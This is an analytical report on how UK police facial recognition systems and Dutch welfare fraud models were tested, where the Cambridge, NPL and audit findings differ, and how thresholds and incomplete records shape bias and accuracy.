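The force had an early hint that the system might be missing people on its watchlist. After the false alert in Southend on 19 October 2024, staff replayed the video with the same watchlist but a threshold of 40 instead of 55. The live system had flagged five people, one of them wrongly. The replay flagged those five and four more, who appeared to be on the watchlist, although staff could not be certain. If all four were on it, the live system had caught four wanted people and missed at least four. They could also have been lookalikes. The NPL's later results suggest that a threshold of 40 would produce about eight false alerts with a crowd of 39,401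 faces and a watchlist of 1,322. Jennings concluded that the replay had revealed no problem with the software.

### The Cambridge studies

Essex Police commissioned Matt Bland and Jacob Verrey of the University of Cambridge to study the system. Their report, *Live Facial Recognition: Accuracy, Watchlists, and Deterrence*, is dated 12 March 2026 and listed on the Essex Police website. It combines studies of the software's accuracy, who appears on watchlists, and whether deployments affect crime.

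For the accuracy study, 188 paid actors walked past marked police vans in Chelmsford during a live deployment in February 2025. The researchers knew which actors were on the watchlist and when they passed, so they could count misses. According to Biometric Update's *Evaluations of Corsight live facial recognition follow Essex Police pause*, the software correctly identified 50.7% of the watchlisted actors at a threshold of 55. False alerts were extremely rare, which is consistent with the force's operational record, but that record did not include misses. The police may have been letting about half of the people they wanted walk past.

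The software recognised men more often than women, and Black actors more often than actors from other ethnic groups. Jennings puts the gap between Black and White actors at about ten people in every hundred. Bland told Wilding and Booth, in *Essex police pauses facial recognition camera use after study finds racial bias*, that an offender who walked past the cameras was more likely to be identified if they were Black. If two equally wanted people walk past the same van and the Black one is more likely to be arrested, the police are enforcing the law unequally, though some readers may not mind because the burden falls on wanted people. The system also does less for the victims of White offenders.

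The study also found a possible difference in false alerts. Wilding and Booth report that four of the six people the software misidentified were Black, although only a quarter of the actors were. If everyone had faced the same risk, four or more of the six would be Black about 4% of the time, and the researchers thought chance alone was unlikely to explain the result. Jennings, however, says the study found no disparity in incorrect identifications at a threshold of 55. Both accounts can be true if some of the six errors occurred only at lower thresholds.

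Big Brother Watch cite the crime study as finding no noticeable impact on crime during or after deployments. This counts against any claim that the vans deter crime. It is weaker evidence against the force's main claim, that the vans help officers find wanted people, because arresting a few suspects a day would hardly change a town's crime figures in the short term. As with the predictive policing trials, readers also need to know how large a fall in crime the study could have detected.

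### The NPL's test of the same software

The National Physical Laboratory's *Accuracy and Equitability Evaluation of Corsight Apollo 4 Live Facial Recognition* (2026) was a technology evaluation. The NPL ran Corsight's software on video it had recorded in London and Cardiff in 2022 for the Met's test, rather than going to Essex. It used 401 of the volunteers from that test and the same large set of custody photographs.

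| | Cambridge | National Physical Laboratory |
|---|---|---|
| Setting | Live police vans in Chelmsford, February 2025 | Recorded video from London and Cardiff, summer 2022 |
| Volunteers | 188 | 401 |
| Recognised at threshold 55 | 50.7% | 89.3% |
| Black compared with White volunteers | About 10 points higher | 3.2 points higher |
| Was the difference between groups statistically significant? | Yes | No |

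The software falsely matched volunteers on 0.17% of passes against a watchlist of 180,000. Scaled down to a list of 1,800, which is close to the size Essex uses, the rate would be about 1 in 57,000, far below the limit of 1 in 1,000 in national police guidance. The NPL considered the software equitable at thresholds of 55 and above.

At lower thresholds the differences became large. At a threshold of 50, with the full watchlist, the software falsely matched Black volunteers on 1.7% of their passes and White volunteers on none. At 40 the rates were 7.0% for Black volunteers, 10.2% for Black women and 0.3% for White volunteers. The custody photographs were split equally between Asian, Black and White people, so an unbalanced watchlist cannot be the cause. At 40 the software also recognised Black volunteers on the watchlist significantly more often than others.

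The software could produce the results of both studies if it gives Black people's faces higher similarity scores in general. At any given threshold, a Black person would then need to look less like a watchlist photo to set off an alert, so the software would recognise more of the Black people on the watchlist and also confuse more Black passers-by with somebody else.

### Why one test found 89% and the other 51%

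Chance cannot explain a gap of nearly 39 points. Even if each of the 188 actors had walked past only once, the Cambridge figure would have a margin of error of about seven points either way.

The test conditions explain more. The NPL recorded its video on bright summer days and told its volunteers to stay in view of the cameras. The software compared them with studio-quality photographs taken the same day. The Cambridge actors walked past Essex's own cameras and vans in February. Even within the NPL's video, recognition ranged from 84% on one day in Oxford Street to 93% at Piccadilly Circus, and the variation between sites was statistically significant. Since two sites in central London differed by nine points in one month, a winter street with different cameras could plausibly differ by much more.

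Corsight updated the software after seeing the Cambridge findings, so it may also have changed between the tests. But the force's operational record also suggests that the video affects the results. At the NPL's rate of 1 in 57,000, the force's 2.6 million scans should have produced about 45 false alerts, but it recorded four. The NPL's rate is uncertain because it comes from seven false alerts involving three people. Still, a camera that often gets a poor view of people's faces will raise fewer alerts, both correct and false. Essex's low false alert rate may therefore have partly the same cause as its misses.

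The disagreement over bias is smaller than it looks. When software recognises nearly everyone, its recognition rates can't differ much between groups. The NPL's 3.2-point difference means the software missed White volunteers about a third more often than Black volunteers. If the Cambridge recognition rates were around 55% for Black actors and 45% for White actors, it missed White actors about a fifth more often.

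The choice of statistical test also matters. The NPL compared all six combinations of ethnicity and gender at once and found that differences like those it saw would arise by chance 15% of the time. Its rates ranged from 86.5% for White men to 94.3% for Black men. Comparing only those two groups, based on the published margins of error, gives a probability of about 0.2%. That exaggerates the evidence because the pair was picked for being furthest apart, but adjusting for all 15 possible pairs still gives roughly 4%. A regulator could reasonably read the NPL's results as weak support for the Cambridge finding instead of a contradiction of it.

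The Cambridge test is the better guide to how many people the system will identify in Essex, because it used Essex Police's equipment on the county's streets. The NPL's test is better for comparing Corsight's software with NEC's, since both ran on the same video. It is also better for finding differences in false matches, because its very large watchlist produces enough errors to study.

### The pause and the regulator's audit

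The force's last deployment of 2025 was on 26 August. Jennings writes that the force stopped after three false alerts in nine days, and lists the pause among its responses to the Cambridge findings. The public learned of the pause seven months later, from an audit by the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator. Computer Weekly's *Essex Police halts live facial recognition over bias and accuracy risks* reported that the ICO wanted the force to reduce the bias and accuracy risks before resuming deployments.

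The ICO audited the force in November 2025, while the cameras were off. It found a "reasonable" level of assurance for live facial recognition and a "high" level for searches of recorded images. These ratings are consistent with the pause because the ICO was judging how the force managed compliance with data protection law. Such audits look at things like policies, records, training and who is responsible for risks. The ICO noted that a working group and a strategic board were monitoring the accuracy and bias problems, and a force that spots a problem and stops is managing its risks well. The ICO did not test the software, so its ratings are not evidence that the software is accurate or fair. The force also cites the ISO 42001 certificate that Corsight obtained in March 2025, but this is not evidence of accuracy or fairness either, because the standard covers how an organisation manages its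 AI work.

By the time of the audit, Essex Police had two reports that reached different conclusions. ecda's *Data Ethics Committee minutes* (2025) record the advice of an independent panel that reviews data projects for public services in Essex. The panel told the force not to ignore either report, and to bring the two research teams together to work out why their results differed. The force asked Paul Taylor, the national police Chief Scientific Adviser, to interpret the results.

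The main decision was where to set the threshold. According to Jennings, the Cambridge researchers thought the force could safely lower it. Taylor advised against going below 50 or above 55. He said that lowering it to 51 would identify 1.7% more people but might not be worth 0.23% more false alerts. Both numbers appear to come from the NPL's test with a watchlist of 180,000. With Essex's average list of about 2,000, the increase in false alerts would be roughly 90 times smaller, or one extra per 39,000 passers-by. The lower threshold could also identify more than 1.7% more people, because half of the wanted actors in Chelmsford scored below 55, whereas few did in the NPL's video.

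Essex Police kept the threshold at 55 and said they had not favoured either report. But they adopted the NPL's conclusion that 55 is "equitable", although the Cambridge researchers had found a significant gap at that setting. The force also relied on its own review of past deployments, which found no disparity after alerts, interventions or arrests but covered only the people the software flagged.

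### The restart

Corsight told the force that it had changed the algorithm to reduce the disparity and was working on further improvements. Vibe 107.6's *Essex Police pauses use of live facial recognition cameras* reported that the force believed the update had corrected the bias. As evidence, Jennings cites the supplier's assurance but no test comparing the new version with the old. The force also tightened its image-quality settings. The system now rejects watchlist photographs with faces under 100 pixels wide, and ignores faces in the live video until they reach 60 pixels, up from 50.

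Deployments resumed in spring 2026. Biometric Update's *Essex Police resume Corsight AI LFR with 57 arrests, no false matches* reports early results of 22 deployments, 353,000 scans, 173 alerts, 143 interventions and 57 arrests. On its website, the force lists one of the new deployments as having no incorrect alerts but one incorrect intervention, so officers may have approached the wrong person even though the software made no false match.

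The absence of false matches does not show that the update helped, because at the earlier rate of one per 650,000 faces, 353,000 scans would usually produce none. Alerts rose from 4.6 to 7.9 per deployment. The software may be recognising more wanted people, but the force may also have chosen better sites or drawn up different watchlists. Alerts per face scanned rose more than threefold, but if the software had already been catching half of the wanted people who passed, better recognition alone could at most have doubled that rate.

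Essex Police (2026) adopted a procedure in April under which it will review its positive interventions every quarter, and Jennings says the reviews will break them down by age, gender and ethnicity. The reviews could reveal a pattern in who gets stopped, but not whether the software still misses White suspects more often than Black ones, especially since the force does not routinely record the ethnic make-up of its watchlists. The force would have to send volunteers past its vans again, with the updated software running, to find that out.

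## The Police National Database: a known bias and a threshold reversed

Essex Police kept their cameras off for months while they dealt with evidence of bias. In September 2024 police chiefs learned that the software every UK force uses to search custody photographs was biased too. They raised the threshold for a match, which reduced the bias, but reversed the change the next month because searches were returning fewer possible suspects.

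### One face against 19 million

The Police National Database pools records from all UK police forces. An officer with a picture of an unknown suspect, perhaps from a shop camera or a video doorbell, can compare it with about 19 million police custody photographs. Police call this retrospective facial recognition. Forces run around 25,000 such searches a month, according to the Home Office's *Summary* (2025) of tests on the software.

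A database search takes one face that police already have a reason to identify and compares it with millions, whereas a live camera compares thousands of passers-by, almost none of them wanted, with a list of perhaps 2,000 faces. The search produces a list of the most similar custody photographs, and nobody has to act on it within seconds. A trained operator looks through the list and passes any match to an investigating officer, who is supposed to find other evidence before acting.

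When a street camera makes a false match, officers may stop a passer-by, whereas a false match in a database search produces a suspect whose photograph police already held and who may have been nowhere near the crime. Some of these people should not be in the database. Computer Weekly cites a 2023 estimate by Fraser Sampson, then the biometrics commissioner for England and Wales, that police were unlawfully holding "probably several million" custody images.

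### What the laboratory measured

The Home Office commissioned the National Physical Laboratory (NPL) to test the algorithm, version 5.5 of a Cognitec product. The NPL's *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025) describes a technology evaluation that used volunteers from the Met's 2022 test and the same 180,000 or so custody images, but with still photographs instead of video. The testers ran 3,513 searches for volunteers who were in the database and 3,914 for volunteers who were not. With no threshold, the software ranked the right person first in all but three of the 3,513 searches.

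Without a threshold, however, the software always returns somebody, even when the suspect is not in the database. In this test, the false positive identification rate is the share of searches for an absent person that return anyone above the threshold.

| Threshold | Right person found | False positives, all | Asian | Black | White | Black women | White women |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 91.9% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
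| 0.85 | 97.4% | 0.2% | 0.2% | 0.6% | 0% | 1.2% | 0% |
| 0.80 | 99.0% | 2.7% | 4.0% | 5.5% | 0.04% | 9.9% | 0.1% |
| 0.75 | 99.5% | 13.1% | 18.6% | 23.7% | 2.4% | 38.5% | 3.2% |
| 0.70 | 99.8% | 32.6% | 43.7% | 51.0% | 11.6% | 71.6% | 14.9% |

The Home Office says the software found the right person in over 99% of searches at the setting police use. It has refused to disclose that setting, but it must be about 0.8 or lower, because the table shows that at 0.85 the software found the right person in only 97.4% of searches. The differences between groups are large in that range. At 0.8, a search for a Black woman who was not in the database was almost 100 times as likely to return a stranger as the same kind of search for a White woman. For Black men, 0.4% of these searches returned a stranger, so a comparison by ethnicity alone would have hidden most of the problem.

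The Home Office says the algorithm is more likely to include some groups wrongly "in a limited set of circumstances". The main one is when the suspect is not in the database, which police cannot know before they search.

None of these rates applies directly to police work. The real database is about 100 times larger than the test one, so it contains far more potential lookalikes. But the volunteers' photographs were mostly sharp and well posed, and a blurred picture from a shop camera tends to get lower scores against everyone, including the right person. The 99% is therefore probably too high for everyday searches, and the false positive rates could be too high or too low.

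The NPL also estimated who would appear on the lists if suspects had the same ethnic and gender mix as people arrested in England and Wales. Black and Asian people made up about 18% of those arrests. At a threshold of 0.7, they would make up 56% of the wrong candidates ranked first. Part of the gap comes from the test database, which held equal numbers of Asian, Black and White faces. The national database probably has a larger share of White faces, and so more White lookalikes.

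### A month at the higher threshold

Police chiefs had the test results more than a year before the public did. Wilding and Boffey, in *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology*, reconstructed the events from documents of the National Police Chiefs' Council (NPCC), which coordinates UK forces. After learning of the NPL's findings in September 2024, the council ordered a higher threshold. Forces complained, and the council reversed the order the following month. According to the documents, the higher threshold had significantly reduced the effect of bias by race, age and gender. The documents also show that the share of searches returning a possible match had fallen from 56% to 14%, and that forces thought "a once effective tactic" now gave results "of limited benefit".

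The problem was partly known before 2024. Home Office tests in 2022 had found more false positives for women than for men, and differences between racial groups.

The Home Office published the NPL's report on 4 December 2025. The data protection regulator, the ICO, had heard about the bias only the week before, about 14 months after the police chiefs. In the ICO's *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025), deputy commissioner Emily Keaney called this disappointing, given the ICO's regular contact with the Home Office and police. The elected commissioners who oversee police forces complained that nobody had told the affected communities or leading figures in the sector. Their association, the APCC (2025), said that the lack of known harm to any individual was "more by luck than design".

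The police did look for bias, through the Home Office, as the Bridges ruling requires, so they are in a better position than South Wales Police were in 2017. But accepting a known bias needs a good reason, and the reason on record is the fall in leads. Pete Fussey, who observed the Met's trials, told Wilding and Boffey that convenience was a weak argument for overriding fundamental rights and was unlikely to survive legal scrutiny.

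### What a lead is worth

The forces' complaint relied on an internal metric, the share of searches that produce an "investigative lead". A search produces a lead when the software returns a possible match, whether or not it is the right person, so lowering the threshold can only raise this figure.

The NPL's rates show how misleading it can be to judge the software by the share of searches that produce a lead. If 150 of the suspects in 1,000 searches are in the database, the software finds 138 of them at a threshold of 0.9 and returns nobody for the other 850 searches, so 14% of searches produce a lead. At 0.7 it finds all 150, but it also returns strangers in 277 of the other 850 searches. The share of searches that produce a lead rises to 43%, about three times as high, but only 12 of the 289 additional leads are right.

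The figure of 150 is invented, and the real searches may have gone differently. Poor pictures of guilty people may have scored just under the higher threshold, in which case the change lost many correct matches. But even the strictest setting in the table found 92% of people in the NPL's test, so if that happened, the official figure of over 99% does not describe real searches. Either most of the lost leads were wrong, or the test is a poor guide to police work and the Home Office cannot rely on it for its accuracy claim.

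Scottish figures suggest that few searches may succeed. Biometric Update's *Poor quality images hold Scottish police facial recognition matches to 2%* reports on a review by Scotland's biometrics commissioner and police inspectorate, which found that many custody images were too poor to use. The 2% and the 56% come from different forces and may count different things, so the gap between them does not measure the number of wrong leads, though it does show why a force needs to record what became of each lead.

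The 56% and 14% figures do not show how many correct matches the police lost at the higher threshold, but the police could measure this. They could take cases in which other evidence, such as DNA, later established who the suspect was, run the original pictures again at both thresholds, and count how often the search found the right person at each.

There is still a reasonable case for the lower threshold. Matches are leads, not evidence, and an operator can quickly discard a wrong candidate, but nobody can recover a correct match that the software never showed. The missed person may be a rapist who attacks someone else. A high threshold also affects groups unequally. At 0.9, the software found 98% of Asian volunteers, 91% of White volunteers and 87% of Black volunteers, so victims of Black offenders would be somewhat less likely to see them caught. This argument is strong only if operators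 reliably reject the wrong candidates.

### Do people catch the errors?

The Home Office says that a trained user and an investigating officer must check every potential match, and that nobody makes a decision on the software's results alone. Its claim that "policing is confident" these practices protect the public from the bias is a testimonial. The NPL excluded operators' decisions from its evaluation, so its results don't show whether people correct the software's mistakes.

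Comparing the faces is also hard because the software has picked the closest lookalikes out of 19 million photographs. If operators in the invented example rejected 95% of the 277 wrong leads, about 14 wrong people would still reach detectives, alongside 150 right ones. At 25,000 searches a month, that would be about 350 wrong people. The check would not remove the bias either. If operators were equally good at rejecting strangers of every ethnicity, Black women would be as over-represented among the wrong people passed to detectives as they were on the original lists.

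When the Home Office published the NPL's report, it said it had asked His Majesty's Inspectorate of Constabulary and Fire & Rescue Services, which inspects police forces, to examine how they use the searches. The inspectorate published its findings in November 2026. Bot Mutiny's *UK Police Inspectors Warn Retrospective Facial Recognition Risks Wrongful Arrests* (2026), citing the Guardian, reports that some investigators did not know that the results were intelligence and not evidence, and that some did not make enough further enquiries before acting on a possible match. In a small number of cases, officers relied so heavily on the results that they took inappropriate action. The inspectors also found that users had uploaded blurred pictures and pictures with several faces, and that the algorithm was still more likely to wrongly flag people from ethnic minorities.

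These findings contradict the assurance that officers always seek other evidence first, but they do not show how often the check fails. To measure that, forces would have to mix searches with known answers into operators' ordinary work and count the wrong matches they accept.

The inspectorate's earlier advice probably increased the number of searches. In 2025 it urged forces to "fully exploit" the technology and to search the available images before closing an investigation (Biometric Update, *UK police urged to increase use of FRT*, 2025). More searches may well solve more crimes, but they also give operators more lists to check.

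By November 2025, forces had reported no wrongful arrests from searches of the national database. This is weak evidence that none occurred, because people questioned or arrested may never learn that a face search produced their name, and Jasleen Chaggar of Big Brother Watch says that police are not logging their use of these searches.

The ICO's audits point to similar weaknesses in record-keeping. *ICO Urges Police to Improve Data Governance in Facial Recognition* (Muncaster, 2026) reports that the regulator audited five forces, including Essex, and that they complied with data protection law less well in database searches than in live use. The urgent improvements it listed include keeping clear records and checking that systems are accurate and fair. The regulator made 107 recommendations, and the forces accepted all of them at least in part, according to Local Government Lawyer's *Police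 forces must make sure there is clear senior oversight*. As in Essex, the audits concerned governance, so a force that follows every recommendation still has to test how often its operators are wrong.

### New York's missing reviews

New York's police also promise a human check. Their published policy, *Facial Recognition* (2026), describes the software as a tool to use alongside human analysis and further investigation. On 17 November 2026, the city's Department of Investigation, which has an inspector general for the police, published a report on how well the force follows its rules. *NYPD facial recognition practices face new scrutiny in watchdog report*, in the newspaper The Chief, says the investigators found that the force largely complied with the city's surveillance transparency law but had gaps in training, oversight and record-keeping.

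The force's Intelligence Division ran about 26,000 facial recognition analyses in 2025, and about a third went ahead without a supervisor's review, according to CaraComp's *Facial Recognition Systems* (2026), which credits the news site Patch. CaraComp sells face-comparison software and has an interest in the subject. Its later post, *Biometrics* (2026), gives the number of unreviewed searches as about 8,700. Searchers also reportedly used photographs of well-known people as stand-ins for suspects, against department policy. A match may be right even if no supervisor reviewed it, but a regulator should ask for records of the checks as well as the rule requiring them.

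The case of Trevis Williams shows what can happen when later checks also fail. Police arrested him in April 2025 after using facial recognition to investigate a public lewdness incident in Manhattan. By his account, the suspect was 5 feet 6 inches tall, and he is 6 feet 2. He spent two days in custody, and his lawyer says prosecutors continued the case even after she offered evidence that he was elsewhere. A court eventually dismissed it. The Legal Aid Society, which represented him, says it has seen seven wrongful arrests involving facial recognition in five years. That count comes from defence lawyers and can include only cases that reached them.

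### The replacement algorithm

The Home Office has bought a new algorithm from Idemia for a national face-matching service. It told Wilding and Boffey that independent testing had found no statistically significant bias. The Home Office's *Summary* (2025) of that testing claims only that, at some settings, the algorithm is highly accurate and its performance does not vary significantly between groups.

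The National Physical Laboratory (2025) tested the new software on the same collection of volunteers' photographs as Cognitec's older software. The collection was large enough to reveal the gaps in the older software, so it would probably have revealed gaps of similar size in the new one, but it could have missed smaller ones. The new test also shares the older test's weakness of using clear pictures. The Home Office planned an operational test for early 2026, followed by an evaluation.

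Cognitec responded that the police had been using an old version. Biometric Update's *UK facial recognition bias report reveals Home Office using outdated Cognitec software* reports that the current version was 5.9, and that the company said upgrades since 5.5 had significantly reduced bias. This is a vendor's claim about its own product, but the Home Office could have had the newer version tested on the same photographs.

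Even with a better algorithm, police will still have to choose a threshold. Cognitec's software also had a setting with no false positives in the NPL's test, and forces rejected a higher setting because it gave them fewer leads. The Home Office says it will base the recommended settings for the new service on the NPL's results and other evidence, and will monitor accuracy and fairness in use. It also says police can consider changing the settings nationally "as a matter of operational policy", as the NPCC did when it reversed the higher threshold in 2024. In November 2026 the government promised an independent watchdog for police technology, which could require forces to publish the threshold and the evidence for any change to it.

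## Welfare fraud models in Rotterdam and Amsterdam

A benefit office learns whether someone committed fraud only if it investigates them, so it never sees the cases it missed, whereas a police officer who follows up a face match can usually find out whether it was right. In the Netherlands, the choice of whom to investigate is also politically sensitive. According to Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025), the national government wrongly accused nearly 35,000 parents, most of them migrants or the children of migrants, of defrauding the childcare benefits system. It had used an algorithm to look for risky claims, though how much the algorithm contributed is unclear. The scandal brought down the government in 2021. By then Rotterdam had been scoring its own benefit recipients for four years, and Amsterdam was building a model meant to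 avoid such mistakes.

### How Rotterdam chose people to investigate

About 30,000 people in Rotterdam receive welfare benefits, and the city regularly re-examines some of them to check that they still qualify. In 2017 it began choosing some of the people to re-examine with a machine learning model it had built with the consulting firm Accenture. The model gave every recipient a score from 0 to 1, and in an average year the city investigated about 1,000 people with the highest scores. It also picked some people at random and ran theme checks on groups such as all the men in one postcode.

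People with high scores were invited to an interview, where an income consultant checked whether their circumstances still matched the benefit. Some investigations only covered documents such as bank statements. In others, investigators visited people's homes, where they reportedly went through the laundry and counted toothbrushes to see who lived there. Small errors could cost people part or all of their benefit and leave them with large repayment demands.

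Rotterdam trained its model on 12,707 people it had already investigated, about half of whom had broken the rules. The training data did not distinguish deliberate fraud from honest mistakes. The model consisted of 500 decision trees, each a short series of yes-or-no questions about a person, and each new tree was built to correct the errors of the earlier ones. The questions drew on 315 facts, including age, gender, neighbourhood, language skills and the length of the person's last relationship.

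Caseworkers' judgements supplied 54 of the 315 inputs. Pulitzer Center's *Inside the Suspicion Machine* (2023) explains that the system converted some written comments to 1 and blank fields to 0. A note that someone "shows no desire to achieve results" therefore had the same effect on the score as a note that they did show that desire.

### Rotterdam's own trial

Gemeente Rotterdam's *Rapport project analytics uitkeringsfraude* (2018), the project team's report to the city, describes how Rotterdam tested the model before relying on it. The first version predicted past cases with 100% accuracy because the records it used included the results of the investigations. After the team removed those results, the model still associated living outside Rotterdam with not being entitled to benefits, because investigators had discovered people's true addresses and entered them afterwards. The team solved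 this by reconstructing what the city had known about each person just before the investigation began.

In 2017 the team ran a live pilot. The city investigated 151 of the 1,000 people with the highest scores and 101 people drawn at random from all recipients. It mixed the two groups, and the investigators did not know who belonged to which. The team counted an investigation as a hit if it led the city to stop a benefit or demand money back.

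| | High scorers | Random group |
|---|---|---|
| People investigated | 151 | 101 |
| Any hit | 40.4% | 30.7% |
| Benefit stopped | 22.5% | 8.9% |
| Money demanded back | 23.8% | 24.8% |

The team wrote in its report that "the model works". It had defined success as a higher hit rate among high scorers. The rate was higher, but the difference was not statistically significant. The true gap could plausibly be anywhere from −2 to +22 percentage points. The difference in stopped benefits was significant, so the model probably found some people who no longer qualified. The team had asked for at least 300 investigations, but the project's steering group cut the number to 250 to save time and staff.

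This was a better test than most systems in earlier sections received, because it had a randomly chosen comparison group and blinded investigators. It also raised two concerns. Every high scorer already appeared in the city's fraud records, compared with 41% of all recipients, and the team feared a self-reinforcing loop in which the same people kept coming up. Most of the strongest inputs described people's dealings with the city, such as letters and appointments, and the team asked whether people with a lot of contact were more likely to commit fraud or only more likely to get caught.

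### What the auditors and reporters found

*Gekleurde technologie* ("coloured technology"), a 2021 report by the city's audit office, Rekenkamer Rotterdam, found that Rotterdam had no complete list of its algorithms and did not evaluate whether they did better than older methods. The 2017 pilot is only a partial exception because it compared the model with chance. The auditors also found that nobody could trace how the city had settled the ethical questions about the fraud model. Recipients could not tell what part the model played in their invitation. The auditors warned that inputs such as low literacy could stand in for other characteristics and bias the results. The city accepted all six of their recommendations.

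The audit led the trade union FNV and the civil rights coalition Platform Burgerrechten (2021) to call on the city council to stop profiling residents until it was clear whether this could be lawful. The city suspended the model in 2021, saying that its own checks had found bias it could not remove, even after changing the inputs four times.

In 2023 Lighthouse Reports, an investigative newsroom, published a reconstruction of the model Rotterdam used in 2020 and 2021. The city had handed over the model and its code but refused to release the training data, which it then disclosed by accident in a file of charts. The reporters could therefore change one fact in the records of thousands of real people and see how their scores changed. To test gender, they made one copy of the data in which everyone was a man and another in which everyone was a woman.

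The model flagged women 1.25 times as often as otherwise identical men, and people with poor Dutch about 2.2 times as often as otherwise identical people with good Dutch. Parents were about twice as likely as non-parents to get a high score, but most of that gap came from circumstances that tend to go with having children. Age affected scores more than any other input, and young people scored highest. Yet the training data included only 52 people under 27, when a representative sample would have had about 880.

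These tests show whom the model flagged, but not whether it was wrong about them. The city would not say which people in the training data had broken the rules, so the reporters could not check whether the groups with high scores had broken them more often.

In the city's own evaluation, the model was 50% better than random selection. Investigators had found irregularities in about 21% of a random sample of recipients. If the 50% refers to that rate, 100 investigations of high scorers would find irregularities in about 32 cases instead of 21, and none in the other 68. Margaret Mitchell, an AI ethics researcher who reviewed the city's performance chart for the reporters, called the model "essentially random guessing". That is a little harsh given the pilot, but the advantage was small for a system with 315 inputs.

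Rotterdam's code included a test for whether the model flagged people of a particular gender, age, district or relationship status too often. The city told the reporters it had never run this test, but its director of income said it had run similar ones, which found some groups over-represented. Yet in 2021 a city councillor insisted there was "no bias in both the input and output".

The city's public description is no more reliable. *Re-examining benefit recipients*, Rotterdam's entry in the national Algorithm Register of government algorithms, states that the model did not process age, but the city's internal evaluations ranked age as the most important input. The entry may describe a later version, but it would mislead readers about the model that chose people in 2020. Rotterdam later abandoned work on a replacement because it could not rule out bias related to nationality or origin.

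### Why fraud records are incomplete

An invented example shows how past investigations can mislead a model. A city has 500 benefit recipients in North and 500 in South, and it overpays 100 people in each. Neighbours in North send in tips, so the city investigates 50 people there and finds 25 overpayments. In South it picks 50 people at random and finds 10.

| | North | South |
|---|---|---|
| Recipients | 500 | 500 |
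| Overpaid, which nobody knows | 100 | 100 |
| Year 1: investigated | 50, after tips | 50, at random |
| Year 1: found | 25 | 10 |
| Rate in the records | 50% | 20% |
| Year 2: investigated | 100 | 0 |
| Year 2: found | 17 | 0 |
| Rate in the records for both years | 28% | 20% |
| True rate among people not yet investigated | 17% | 20% |

A model trained on the first year's records predicts that people in North are two and a half times as likely to be overpaid. Tips explain the whole difference, but the model's data cover only where people live and what investigators found. The city follows the model, carries out all 100 of its next investigations in North and finds 17 more cases. After it adds these to the training data, North still looks riskier. By then South is the better place to look, because 90 undetected overpayments remain there, but they don't appear in the records.

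Testing the model on older records would not reveal the problem. The city could hold back some of the first year's cases, check the model's predictions against them, and find that people in North were overpaid more often. But those cases come from the same tips, so the test measures how well the model reproduces past investigations, not how well it finds overpayments.

Rotterdam's training data mixed people the city had chosen at random, through tips and in theme checks, and the city declined to say how many of each. If most tips had been about women, for example, the model would have learned to associate women with fraud. Investigators can also skew the records even when the selection is fair, because they will find more in the files they examine more closely.

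As with street cameras, the office can calculate the model's precision from its records, but not how many cases the model missed. To count those, the office would have to investigate some people whom the model did not flag.

### Amsterdam's Smart Check

Amsterdam began designing its model, Smart Check, in 2019 and knew about most of these difficulties. Smart Check assessed new welfare applications, not people already receiving welfare. A caseworker normally reads each application and sends suspicious ones to the investigations department, which can ask for bank records or visit the applicant's home. More than half of those investigations found nothing wrong. The city wanted a model that would send fewer people for investigation and be right more often.

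Smart Check used an explainable boosting machine, a type of model that shows how much each input adds to the score. It had 15 inputs, including the applicant's assets, earlier benefits and number of registered addresses. The city left out gender, nationality and age, and tried to leave out postcodes and other facts that could stand in for ethnicity. It trained the model on 3,400 past investigations and sent applications that scored above 0.56 for further checks.

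The consulting firm Deloitte, the city's data protection officer and its personal data commission all approved the project, but the Participation Council, a committee of benefit recipients and advocates, did not. The city cut the number of inputs and dropped age at the council's urging. In March 2022 the council still asked for the experiment to end, arguing that screening every applicant was disproportionate when only about 3% of applications were fraudulent. That figure may be incomplete because it leaves out any cases that caseworkers missed. Caseworkers flagged about 7% of people, and investigators found a problem with fewer than half of those, which gives roughly 3%.

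The city also had to choose a definition of fairness. Lighthouse Reports, which later analysed the model with the city's cooperation, calculated four fairness measures for the original version.

| Measure | Dutch applicants | Non-Dutch applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the group flagged | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Share of the group wrongly flagged | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| Share wrongly flagged among people with nothing to investigate | 25.9% | 43.9% |
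| Share of flags that were wrong | 39.6% | 33.3% |

The model looks biased against non-Dutch applicants on the first three measures and against Dutch applicants on the last. Amsterdam chose to equalise the share of each group wrongly flagged, reasoning that a pointless investigation is the harm and that every group should bear it equally. This share is also easier to calculate, because the city only has to investigate the people it flags. To calculate the share wrongly flagged among people with nothing to investigate, it would also need to know how many unflagged applicants had nothing to investigate.

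### What the tests before launch showed

Amsterdam ran the original model on applications from April 2021 to March 2022, and experts re-examined the ones it flagged, with no consequences for the applicants. The model wrongly flagged people with a non-Western nationality almost twice as often as people with a Western one, and men 14% more often than women. The city also measured its caseworkers' errors, which few agencies do, and found that they, by contrast, wrongly flagged women and Dutch nationals more often.

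To correct the model, the city reweighted its training data so that some past cases counted for more and others for less. In an invented example, the data contain 100 non-Western applicants, 60 of whom deserved investigation, and 100 Western applicants, 40 of whom did. The city could count each of the 60 as 0.83 of a case and each of the 40 as 1.25. Among applicants who did not deserve investigation, it could count each non-Western applicant as 1.25 and each Western applicant as 0.83. Each group would then have 50 weighted cases of each kind, so the model could no longer improve its predictions by using non-Western nationality, or traits that go with it, as a sign that an applicant deserved investigation.

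Reweighting largely worked on the old applications. The model wrongly flagged nearly equal shares of Western and non-Western applicants, and it was 20% more accurate than caseworkers in internal tests. But other gaps widened, including the one between full-time parents and other people. The model had already wrongly flagged full-time parents more often. The city had not checked for this gap because it had not looked at whether applicants had children.

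The old applications were also an imperfect test of the reweighted model, because experts had re-examined only those that the original model flagged. If only the reweighted model flagged an application, the city may have had just a caseworker's earlier decision to compare it with.

Based on these results, the city claimed in *Researchworthiness*, its public Algorithm Register entry for Smart Check, that the model treated groups more equally than existing practice did on almost all sensitive characteristics, judged applications better than staff, and would lead to fewer unnecessary investigations. The entry, last updated in September 2025, marks the system as out of use but still contains these claims and does not mention the pilot results.

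### What the pilot showed

In mid-2023 Amsterdam ran nearly 1,600 new applications through the model, this time with real consequences for applicants. The model flagged more applicants for investigation than caseworkers had, and was about as likely to be right. The bias had also changed direction. Dutch applicants were now more likely than others to be wrongly flagged, and women were 22% more likely than men.

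The threshold probably explains the extra investigations. More than half the cases in the training data had deserved investigation, but caseworkers flagged only about 7% of people in practice, so a threshold that suited the training data was too low for live use. A higher one could have fixed this.

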